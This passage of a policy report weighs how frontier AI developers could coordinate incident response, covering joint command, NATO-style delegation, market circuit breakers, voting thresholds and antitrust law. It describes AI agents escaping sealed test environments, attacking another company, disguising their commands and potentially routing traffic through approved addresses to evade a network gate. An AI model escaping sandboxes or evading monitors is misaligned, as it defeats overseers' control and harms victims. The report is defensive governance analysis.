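| Open its weights or private reasoning to investigators | Alder | Ask for particular records |
| Restart tests, resume training or release the model | Alder | Object in writing |
| Block traffic or suspend the servers | Elm, if its contract allows | Ask Elm to act |
| Withdraw the test environment | Hazel | Stop using it |
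| Remove the agents' files from a victim's machines | The victim | Offer instructions and engineers |

Only the model's owner can take the first three actions. Elm could stop the tests by suspending Alder's servers, but that might also cut off Alder's customers and destroy evidence. The other members could send their objection to Alder's board and to the government the same day. Alder then decides, and the record shows both that the decision was Alder's and that the others objected. If Alder waits, the command can close on Friday after assigning each unfinished job to a named person. Outside reviewers should write the final account, including how Alder handled the first alarm.

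### Would this work better than separate responses?

Unified command wouldn't have sped up the response in the first 35 minutes. Elm and Alder each acted alone, and a rule that made the engineer wait for a meeting would have been harmful. Unified command helps once the companies need one another's evidence. Without Alder's alert, Birch might have taken weeks to discover its own incident. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no such arrangement in July 2026.

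Most of that speed has to come from preparation. The Conficker defenders announced their group 12 weeks after the worm appeared, even though many of them already knew one another. Developers could do better with an up-to-date list of people who can make decisions at night, and a contract that their lawyers have already read. They should also hire a few permanent staff to keep records and follow up on unfinished work, since volunteers soon tire.

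The companies would have to trust one another more than they do when exchanging warnings, because competitors' engineers would be working on the same problem for days. They still wouldn't need to see everything. Birch and Cedar need to know how the agents got out of Hazel's environment, but not how Alder trained its model. The investigators would need much wider access, so Alder should help choose them before an incident and shouldn't be able to dismiss them during one.

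Each task in the plan has an owner, so it is fairly easy to find out who was responsible if it isn't done. Responsibility for joint decisions is harder to establish. If the command publishes a wrong number, Alder might blame the investigators, and the investigators might blame Alder's missing logs. The planning chief should therefore record who supplied each figure, who approved it and who disagreed.

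The conflict of interest is the hardest problem. The company that caused the incident should stay in the command because only its people can stop the model and read its private records. The lesson of Deepwater Horizon is to let that company do the repair while other people measure the damage and speak for the group. But officials could give BP orders, and they can't give orders to Alder. Unless the government gets that power, or Alder agrees beforehand to hand over certain decisions, unified command can't prevent a reckless restart, though it can make one embarrassing for Alder.

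### Joint exercises

Responders learn to work together mainly by practising. The U.S. Fire Administration recommends that teams train together at least three or four times a year, because most fire departments rarely face a major disaster. Starting in 2000, federal agencies took part in four large exercises that simulated terrorist attacks. The National Response Team concluded that the exercises showed clear advantages to using a unified command.

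The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held exercises in June and September 2024 in which officials and AI companies talked through invented AI security incidents. Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first. The agency used the results in a voluntary playbook published in January 2025. The playbook deals mostly with how companies and the government share information, and it leaves open who would direct a joint response. Developers may have held joint exercises of their own in 2025 or 2026 without announcing them.

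A useful exercise for frontier developers would begin at night, with no warning to the duty staff. The organisers could give one company logs that understate the damage and see whether the others notice. They could also make a key manager unreachable and have two leaders disagree about restarting a test. Afterwards, the organisers should publish how long it took to stop the model, warn the other companies and reach the victim.

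## Which powers could be delegated in advance, and who could trigger them?

Under unified command, the hypothetical developer Alder could restart its tests even if every other member objected. Integrated command would limit that freedom by having Alder agree beforehand that, in a defined emergency, a joint commander may take a few chosen actions on its systems without asking again. Armies have long lent authority in this way, because a government may want a foreign general to direct its troops for a while without giving them up.

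### What NATO's members hand over

NATO fights mostly with troops that its member countries lend it. Each loan gives NATO a stated level of authority over those troops, and *AJP-01*, the alliance's main doctrine, defines the levels.

| Degree | What the commander may do |
|---|---|
| Full command | Give any order, on operations or administration. Only the troops' own country has this authority |
| Operational command | Assign missions, deploy units and move them between subordinate commanders |
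| Operational control | Direct units on a specific task, usually within limits of function, time or place |
| Tactical command | Assign tasks within a mission that a higher commander has set |
| Tactical control | Direct detailed movements, usually in one locality |

A country that lends troops to NATO normally transfers operational command or operational control and keeps full command. Suppose Canada lends a battalion under operational control to guard one province for six months. The NATO commander can choose which towns it guards, but can't give half of it a separate job, discipline its soldiers or take it to another province. Canada can bring the battalion home early. The Netherlands ended its main mission in Afghanistan in 2010, after its coalition government collapsed over whether to extend it.

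Every contingent therefore has two chains of command, one through NATO and one back to its own government. NATO expects a successful commander to rely routinely on communication and consensus rather than on formal authority. Although this is the tightest of the designs, developers that adopted it should expect their joint commander to work the same way.

### Caveats in Afghanistan

A government can also attach caveats to the troops it lends, and most did in Afghanistan. In *Comparing Caveats*, Saideman and Auerswald studied the NATO mission up to 2009, drawing on about 85 interviews with officials and officers. They cite NATO generals who put the number of known restrictions at between 50 and 80. Nobody knew how many unwritten ones there were. Each contingent had a "red card" holder, an officer who could tell the NATO commander that the country would not take part in an operation.

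Saideman and Auerswald rated the caveats of the 16 countries with more than 500 troops there. Six had tight caveats, four had medium and four had loose. The other two, Canada and France, began with medium caveats and later loosened them.

The restrictions caused delays. In 2004 Canadian officers had to ask Ottawa before any unusually risky operation, and the answer sometimes took 24 hours or more. The Canadian general leading NATO's effort in Kabul had to look for other countries' troops while he waited for his own government. Several Canadian officers said that after a mass prison escape in 2008, a French training team and its Afghan battalion arrived about a day late because the team needed permission from Paris.

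Other caveats stopped troops from acting at all. German teams stayed behind when the Afghan battalions they had trained left the north to fight elsewhere. Until their government relaxed the rule in 2009, German soldiers also couldn't fire on fighters who had begun to retreat or change position. *NATO at War* (2014), the opening chapter of Auerswald and Saideman's later book, argues that caveats, limits on troop numbers and equipment shortages together gave the insurgents breathing room and forced the United States to nearly double its force. It is hard to tell how much of this the caveats alone caused.

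But some of these troops would probably not have come without caveats. Germany's parliament had to approve each deployment and renew it every year, and the governing parties had to agree on terms that their more reluctant members could accept. Eight of the 16 countries had coalition governments for at least part of the period, and of those eight, only Denmark had loose caveats. *NATO in Afghanistan* (Auerswald and Saideman, 2014) drew on more than 250 interviews and again found that coalition governments restricted their troops differently from presidents and single-party governments. A developer will probably attach more caveats if its safety team, its lawyers and a large investor all have to approve a delegation than if its founder controls the company.

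Canada sped up military decisions in the field without giving up control of its troops. When Rick Hillier commanded the NATO force in 2004, he had to call Ottawa whenever he wanted to overrule the Canadian colonel in charge of Canada's troops. When he became head of the Canadian armed forces in 2005, he let officers in the field act first and explain afterwards. One of them, David Fraser, told Saideman and Auerswald, "Everything I did over there was notification, not approval". Canada's politicians still decided where the troops went and how long they stayed.

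A developer could make the same change for a few narrow powers. It would set the limits in advance, and the commander would inform its duty officer of each action without waiting for a reply. The developer could attach caveats if it wrote them down. Officers in Afghanistan particularly disliked unwritten caveats, which a commander might discover only in the middle of an operation. Joint exercises would help to expose unwritten caveats, because a company that forgot to mention a restriction is likely to remember it during a simulated shutdown of its servers.

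### A halt that nobody has to order

Stock exchanges have gone further by coordinating trading halts without a commander. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%. The next year the exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that stop trading everywhere at once. According to a 1998 staff report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, these planned halts would replace the improvised, destabilising ones that can occur when buyers disappear.

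The current rule uses the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and compares it with the previous day's close. The SEC sets out three thresholds:

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. Computers calculate the three levels before the market opens and then check the index every second. When the index crosses a level, they send a message, and the exchanges halt trading in every share.

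Before 2020, the market-wide breaker had stopped trading on only one day, 27 October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, it halted trading on four days, each time at the 7% level. On 16 March the index crossed that threshold one second after the market opened, faster than any committee could have reacted. Staff from the exchanges and their regulators were already on a conference call before each halt, but they used the call to coordinate and didn't have to decide whether to stop the market.

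CME, an important exchange where traders buy and sell contracts on the future value of the index, still halted trading by hand. It didn't receive the automatic messages, so its staff waited for the announcement on the call and stopped trading about a minute after each breach. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts between the breaches and the halts. These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request.

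The MWCB Working Group concluded that the breakers had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were partly judging a system they ran themselves, but a separate study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, also found that the halts helped on balance. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, but people traded more and bought the shares that had fallen hardest. The halts gave traders 15 minutes to think, but they didn't prevent losses, and the index still closed 12% down on 16 March.

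OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for its own staff, who are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. A joint rule needs a measurement that every member trusts. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close can halt US stock trading, but AI has no comparable measure of danger. Developers could instead agree to act on narrower facts. For example, if a supposedly sealed test environment sends traffic to an address outside an approved list, a network gate could close and every member could receive a warning.

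On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue. Such a gate would have stopped the test at the first breach of the seal. The gate would have to check the real traffic, because a developer can wrongly believe an environment is offline, as Anthropic did with its contractor's. It would not stop an agent with legitimate internet access, like the one that entered the Australian Medicare portal.

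Agents might also learn to avoid the gate. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands, and an agent could send its traffic through an approved address. Developers would therefore have to test the gate often and keep people watching for what it missed. The exchanges' data systems test the circuit breakers four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two of those tests. The gate would probably need a test every week or so because agents, unlike share prices, can try to evade controls.

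### What a developer could hand over

Delegation suits actions that the owner can undo within hours and that are much more useful when taken early. It also helps if the members can describe in advance when someone should take them. Each power in this table could meet these criteria.

| Power | What the joint commander could do | What the commander could not do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a warning | Tell members and likely victims the agreed facts | Name an unreleased model or describe how it works | The sender corrects or withdraws it |
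| Suspend a compromised account | Block logins by accounts linked to the incident | Open the account or read its files | After 24 hours, or when the owner has checked the account |
| Isolate a test environment | Cut the network connection of an environment on an agreed list | Touch servers that customers use, or delete anything | After 12 hours, unless the members extend it |
| Hold a restart | Keep a halted test from resuming for up to 72 hours | Stop other work or delay a release | Automatically, after which the owner decides |

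Alder would keep the equivalent of full command. The joint commander would have something like operational control, within limits of function, place and time. Alder's engineers could build these limits into the commander's password, so that it could only be used to disconnect a listed test environment. Someone who stole the password could then interrupt Alder's research for a few hours but couldn't take its models.

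The power to hold a restart would be the hardest to negotiate, because it is the only one that overrides an owner who knows about the problem and wants to carry on. In the earlier example, a 72-hour hold would have delayed Alder's restart from Wednesday to Saturday and given the investigators more time. Alder would have lost three days of testing, which is annoying but tolerable. If the members could renew the hold indefinitely, they could keep a competitor's research shut down for months, so they should be able to use it only once per incident.

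Developers would probably keep three larger powers: releasing, retraining and permanently shutting down their own models. A release decision normally takes days or weeks, so delegating it would save little time, and it depends on commercial judgements that competitors shouldn't make for one another. Retraining changes the product and requires detailed knowledge of how the owner built it. A permanent shutdown can't be undone, and deleting a model may destroy evidence that investigators need. In each case, a temporary measure such as suspending the model's accounts can give the owner time to decide.

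Developers will attach caveats even to the narrow powers. Cedar might reasonably refuse to let others isolate an environment that shares hardware with a hospital's service, but it should then say who will isolate it and how quickly that person can be reached at night. Each developer's board could also renew the delegation every year, as the German parliament did with its troop deployments. Directors would then be less likely to be shocked when somebody uses a power, because they would have voted for it recently.

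### Proposals for joint pauses

Some researchers want developers to agree on much broader stops. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out one scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, published in 2023:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its owner pauses certain research and development.
3. The owner or an auditor notifies the other developers, who pause related work.
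4. The developers analyse the danger and put precautions in place.
5. They resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

In the loosest version, only public pressure makes developers pause. In stricter versions, they sign an agreement, share a single auditor, or are legally required to pause.

Like a stock-market circuit breaker, this scheme is triggered by a condition that the members set beforehand, but a failed safety test is a much less reliable trigger than a fall in a share index. In the earlier example of a common testing body, slightly more than half of the models that failed its tests were sound. If each failure stopped work at every developer, such mistakes would be very expensive. Developers could also argue at length about which work is "related". The scheme would be more practical if it began with one well-understood danger and a short pause, and if competition law allowed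 it.

Other proposals are less specific, including Hassabis's idea that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown. In 2025 Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development around the world. It would depend mainly on governments and would take the largest decisions away from the companies. As of early December 2026, no frontier developers were publicly known to have adopted a joint pause agreement or a shared shutdown procedure.

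### One member or all of them?

An automatic rule covers only the emergencies its designers foresaw. For other emergencies, the members have to decide who can start a joint response. Letting any member start one makes the response fast, but one nervous engineer can then cause a false alarm. If all members must agree, one absent or stubborn member can block the response.

Sah and Stiglitz analysed this choice for organisations that accept or reject projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares polyarchies, where a project goes ahead as soon as one member approves it, with hierarchies, where it needs approval at every level. A polyarchy accepts more good projects than a hierarchy but also more bad ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees, where a project needs approval from at least k of n members.

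If each member approves with probability p, independently of the others, the committee approves with probability

P = the sum, from j = k to j = n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The same formula works for a shutdown if p is the probability that a member votes for one.

In this example with invented numbers, five developers each have a 0.6 probability of recognising a real emergency and a 0.02 probability of mistaking a harmless event for one. Each takes 6 hours on average to agree. These times are independent and exponentially distributed, so a developer that hasn't yet agreed has the same chance of doing so in the next hour, however long it has already taken.

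| Members who must agree | Average time to agree | Real emergencies detected | False alarms per harmless event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1.2 hours | 99% | 9.6% |
| Any two | 2.7 hours | 91% | 0.4% |
| Any three | 4.7 hours | 68% | Under 0.01% |
| All five | 13.7 hours | 8% | Almost none |

With five members deliberating, the first agrees after an average of 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 hours. The second agreement takes another 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 hours and the third another 6 ÷ 3 = 2 hours, for a total of 4.7. The last two add 3 and 6 hours, bringing the total to 13.7. If each member has a 0.4 chance of missing a real emergency, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. At least one member therefore notices it 99% of the time, while all five notice it only 8% of the time.

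The times in the table assume that every member eventually agrees. If the members who miss the danger never agree, the average wait in the emergencies the group does detect rises to 2.3 hours when one member must agree, 5.4 hours when two must and 8.6 hours when three must.

Requiring unanimity would make the group nearly useless here, because it would miss 92% of real emergencies. If any one member could act, and the group looked into 50 harmless events a year, it would have about five false alarms a year, and members would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Requiring two members would reduce this to about one false alarm every five years.

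#### When members make the same mistakes

Real developers wouldn't judge independently. They might all rely on the same contractor's logs or wait to see what the largest company thinks. In the extreme case, four developers copy the fifth, and every rule in the table gives the same result as one developer deciding alone: 6 hours, 60% detection and 2% false alarms.

A middle case is more realistic. Suppose the developers copy one judgement in half of all events and judge independently in the other half.

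| Members who must agree | Real emergencies detected | False alarms per harmless event |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 79% | 5.8% |
| Any three | 64% | 1.0% |
| All five | 34% | 1.0% |

If any one member can act, the group now catches 79% of real emergencies instead of 99%. Requiring three or five votes protects much less against false alarms than before, with the rate rising from almost none to about one in every 100 harmless events. Requiring unanimity catches more emergencies than before, but only because the members no longer check one another. To keep their judgements more independent, the developers could each examine different evidence, such as the owner's logs, the cloud provider's traffic records or the victim's systems, and write down their answers before hearing the others.

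In Sah and Stiglitz's model, everyone has the same goal and differs only in judgement, but developers also have different interests. Birch may profit from shutting down Alder's service, and Alder may lose money by admitting the danger is real. Alder shouldn't be able to use its vote to block an action against its own systems, and a direct competitor's vote shouldn't be enough to start one. Outside investigators, a cloud provider with no stake in any of the developers, or a common testing body could hold some of the votes.

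### Different triggers for warnings and shutdowns

A needless shutdown can disrupt a hospital's work, which is far more harmful than a needless warning that wastes a few engineers' mornings. Sah and Stiglitz provide a way to account for this difference when setting the number of votes an action requires. The odds against a real emergency are multiplied by the harm of acting needlessly, then divided by the benefit of acting when the emergency is real. The higher the result, the more members should have to agree. For the five independent developers in the illustration, one vote is best if the result is below about 0.8, two if it is between 0.8 and 61, and three if it is between 61 and about 4,500.

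Suppose that one in 100 suspicious events is a real emergency, which makes the odds 99 to 1 against. This rate and the relative costs in the table are invented.

| Action | Cost of acting needlessly, as a share of the benefit of acting rightly | Result | Members who should agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a warning | 1/200 | 0.5 | One |
| Isolate a test environment | 1/10 | 9.9 | Two |
| Suspend a service with customers | Equal | 99 | Three |

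Nobody knows the real costs this precisely, but the ranges are wide enough that rough estimates will do. A developer that thought isolation cost three times as much as the table assumes would still want two votes. The results would change more if members copied one another, because a second or third vote would then add less information.

The calculation leaves out the time members take to vote. If agents can move from one company's systems to another's in an hour, a group that needs 2.7 hours to isolate an environment will act too late. The members could solve part of this problem by acting first and voting afterwards. One member, or the joint commander's duty officer, could isolate a test environment immediately, but the isolation would end after 12 hours unless two others agreed to extend it. The time limit reduces the harm a mistake can do, so it makes sense to require fewer votes at the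 start. A member that repeatedly raised baseless alarms could lose the right to act alone for a few months.

Services that customers use need more caution, and the joint commander in the earlier table would have no power over them. If developers later decided to delegate the power to suspend a service temporarily, three votes would be a sensible minimum, and a list would name customers, such as hospitals, that keep their access. The owner could always suspend its own service sooner.

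### What delegation would gain and cost

An automatic gate is the only joint design that could act within seconds. A duty officer with standing authority could act within minutes. In many emergencies delegation would save no time, because the owner can stop its own model just as fast. It is useful when the owner hasn't noticed the problem, can't be reached or has underestimated it, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. Delegated powers could plausibly have prevented that attack, but only if the gate had detected the agents' route out or an outsider with the power to hold a restart had asked the right questions.

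Developers would need more trust for this than for any other design short of a merger. Alder would have to believe that the commander won't use the power to help a competitor and won't lose the password. The commander should therefore be a neutral employee with no shares in any developer, and the first powers should apply only to test environments. Alder would also want the right to withdraw its delegation at any time, as governments can with their troops. If it did so during an incident, the commander should immediately tell the other members and Alder's board, so that Alder couldn't withdraw quietly.

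The system could log every action, so it would be easy to see who used a delegated power, but harder to decide who was to blame for a bad rule. If a gate closes needlessly, the commander can point to the rule, and the members can say that they approved it a year ago. NATO holds that commanders who delegate authority keep overall responsibility for their commands. On that principle, Alder would still answer to its customers for accepting the rule, and the joint commander would answer for any use outside the rule's limits. The members should also name one person who is responsible for each threshold and can change it quickly.

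Developers will probably set some thresholds badly at first. In 1997, circuit breakers closed the stock market early after it fell about 7%. Many people considered this an overreaction, and the exchanges raised the thresholds the following year. Developers could avoid some of these mistakes by testing each new rule for a few months. During the test, the gate would stay open but record each time the rule would have closed it. Members could then compare those records with actual events before connecting the gate to anything.

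## Do competition and liability law allow this cooperation?

Competition law mostly allows frontier developers to warn one another, test one another's models and write common standards. An agreement to delay releases is much riskier legally, even if everyone who signs it wants to prevent a disaster. Liability law doesn't forbid any of this, but what a company writes about its failures may later be used against it in a lawsuit.

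### How the law judges agreements between competitors

Customers benefit when each company fears that another will offer something better or cheaper. Competitors can remove that fear by agreeing to hold back, so section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the worst kinds, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason:

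1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or reducing quality.
2. The companies show that it also helped competition, for example by making a new product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Companies can defend an agreement if it improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only necessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition. Companies can also break the law without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing software, that EU enforcers need only show a concerted practice or an exchange of information.

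| Activity | United States | European Union | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing security warnings | Rule of reason, with favourable official guidance | Usually lawful without commercially sensitive details | Low |
| Sharing test methods and results | Rule of reason | Usually lawful for methods, but results for unreleased models can reveal a company's plans | Low to moderate |
| Agreeing common standards | Rule of reason, with attention to whether the standard shuts out competitors | Usually lawful if anyone can take part, the process is transparent, nobody has to comply and access is fair | Moderate |
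| Agreeing to delay releases | A court might condemn it with little or no study of its effects | Probably a restriction by object, which the companies would have to justify | High |

In guidance from 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies had in mind technical facts, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it. A warning about a hole in a contractor's sandbox fits this description well, but the launch date of the model that found the hole does not.

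Companies can misuse safety standards to harm competitors. In the 1970s, an executive of a company that made safety devices for boilers also sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and his company used it to win over customers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. A shared testing body could face similar claims if a developer's employee helped fail a competitor's model.

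Developers that agreed to delay releases would probably argue that racing one another is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an American engineering society used a similar defence for banning its members from bidding against one another on price. It believed that such bidding would lead to shoddy and unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Developers would have a better case if they delayed only until they had repaired a specific flaw in software they all used, though they would still be taking a considerable legal risk.

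The European Commission distinguished technical cooperation from collective restraint in a 2021 case. It found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had used technical meetings to avoid competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other joint work, such as standardising the filler opening for the cleaning fluid. AI developers, by contrast, would be agreeing to be more careful, which should help them justify a delay. But they would have to justify it, because Article 101 specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development.

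### The dispute over a waiver

Dario Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September 2026 and wanted the American government to mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them. He thought the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied for OpenAI that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, also thought the three companies could talk about safety without a waiver.

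FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was hostile to the idea. He said on 15 September that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He suspected them of wanting barriers against new competitors. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. His predecessor Lina Khan, who served under President Biden, agreed that existing laws were sufficient.

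The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who leads its antitrust work, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance to address AI. He said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This went well beyond the "narrow waiver" Amodei had described in September.

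Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and CNA quotes him as saying that the dispute is "over who writes them". He objects to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules under the protection of a waiver. In law, a cartel is an agreement between competitors to restrict what they charge or sell, and an agreed slowdown might fit that description.

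Amodei and Altman may both be right, because the answer depends on what the companies want to discuss. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says that genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. His argument is persuasive for warnings and tests. Amodei is right that developers need legal protection if they want to agree on how fast to improve their models, but that doesn't mean they should get it. Mondaq points out that each company can already slow its own development.

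### The lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (still widely known as xAI). Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide and collect treble damages, which are three times what the subscribers lost.

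*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' support as acceptance. It also presents his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs object to an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

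The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case is probably the claim that there was an agreement. Altman and Musk endorsed a general idea, but that isn't obviously a promise to do anything, and Musk soon said that he didn't accept Amodei's whole plan. Still, the case gives company lawyers a reason to worry about friendly posts on social media. It also shows the limits of waivers from officials, because the FTC and the Justice Department can promise not to sue but can't stop customers from suing. Even official encouragement gives little protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices.

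### Bills and guidance

Congress can protect companies from private lawsuits, and some members have tried. In July 2026, one senator and one representative from each party introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Developers could share information and assistance to counter threats such as theft, distillation and adversaries' use of American models as weapons, according to a summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and prove in court that the exemption applied. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal.

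The bill seems designed to address attacks by outsiders. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the accidents with Irregular's test environment began with the developers' own models, and none of the summary's examples clearly covers such cases. A related amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee appears to go further by protecting some agreed delays, since it would require companies to notify the attorney general and the FTC of a "delay or limitation" and describe the risk and the scope of the restriction.

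Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). No AI exemption is known to have become law by early December.

Most antitrust experts on a panel assembled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for greater safety. Another said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

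No update to the 2014 guidance is publicly known. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a reminder to companies of their existing obligations when they use AI.

### The protections that already exist

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
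| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Signs of cyberattacks and ways to stop them | Most other AI dangers, and release decisions | Last known extension ended on 30 September 2026 |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and standards development | Agreements to restrict members' other research | Permanent |
| Business review letter | A plan that companies describe to the Justice Department in advance | Lawsuits by customers, competitors and states | Available |
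| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Agreements that the government sponsors for national defence | Anything outside the approved plan | Permanent |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives the strongest protection to companies that share warnings. It exempts them from federal antitrust law and protects them from some other lawsuits when they share signs of an attack for cybersecurity purposes, if they first remove irrelevant personal details. OpenAI could have relied on it to tell other developers what methods its agents used against Hugging Face. The Act would not cover a finding that a model can help make biological weapons. It also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, as some distillation may do.

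Congress let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025, then revived it for short periods, most recently until 30 September 2026. A developer that wants to rely on it should check whether Congress has renewed it again. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force keeps its protection.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, they also face only ordinary damages instead of triple damages. If a jury found that 20 million subscribers had each lost $10, the developers would owe $200 million instead of $600 million. A joint project to build safety tests could qualify, but a promise to stop other research generally could not. The Act also protects bodies that write standards, as long as they are open, balance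 different interests and allow appeals. This protection doesn't cover the companies taking part, so the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might be better protected than its founders.

In a business review letter, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2000 it approved an electricity research group's proposal to exchange information about cybersecurity. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department reopened its business review programme on 8 July 2026, but on 5 August withdrew a letter it had given another company in 1987. That letter had lasted 39 years, so a letter can remain useful for a long time. Developers should still ask for a new one when their plans change, and they can't assume that a later administration will agree with an earlier letter.

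The Defense Production Act may be the closest thing to Amodei's waiver. It gives companies an antitrust defence if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and the attorney general has approved. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic. It could plausibly do the same for an AI emergency that threatened national defence, with officials supervising the meetings. A general slowdown would be much harder to fit under the Act, and the current administration seems unlikely to sponsor one.

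### When a warning becomes evidence

An antitrust exemption wouldn't necessarily protect a developer from lawsuits by people its model had harmed. In an American lawsuit, the injured party can normally demand relevant documents, including messages between competitors. Suppose the hypothetical developer Alder tells its competitor Birch that Alder's sandbox leaks, and two weeks later Alder's agents escape and damage a payroll company. Alder's message would help the payroll company prove that Alder knew of the danger.

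A warning can also be evidence against the company that receives it. If Alder tells Cedar about a faulty sandbox and Cedar keeps using it, people harmed by Cedar's agents can cite the warning in court. Leaving the sharing centre to stay ignorant would be a bad way for Cedar to avoid liability, because a court can also blame a company for not taking precautions it should have known about. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable after the barges they were towing sank in a storm. The tugs lacked working radios that could have picked up a weather warning, and the court didn't accept other owners' neglect of radios as an excuse.

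Common standards work in a similar way. If a developer breaks a standard it helped to write, anyone suing it has a strong argument. Following the standard gives the developer a good defence, but not a complete one. The body that wrote the standard can be liable too. In 1996 New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, which had not recommended a test that could have kept some HIV-infected blood out of transfusions. A testing body would therefore need insurance, and should be careful about describing a model as "safe".

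The EU is making it easier to bring claims against software companies. Its new product liability rules will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. They mainly help individuals who suffer injury or property damage, so a company like Hugging Face would need to bring a claim under other laws.

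Publicly traded companies have further duties. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, they must disclose a serious cyberattack on their own systems within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. This rule could easily cover a publicly traded company attacked by an AI agent. It is less clear whether it would cover the agent's developer, but no company may mislead investors about its risks. If Anthropic praised its safeguards in a share offering while telling competitors that those safeguards had failed, investors could use the private report as evidence against it. Engineers who receive such a report also must not trade shares based on it until the information is public.

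### What hospitals can keep private

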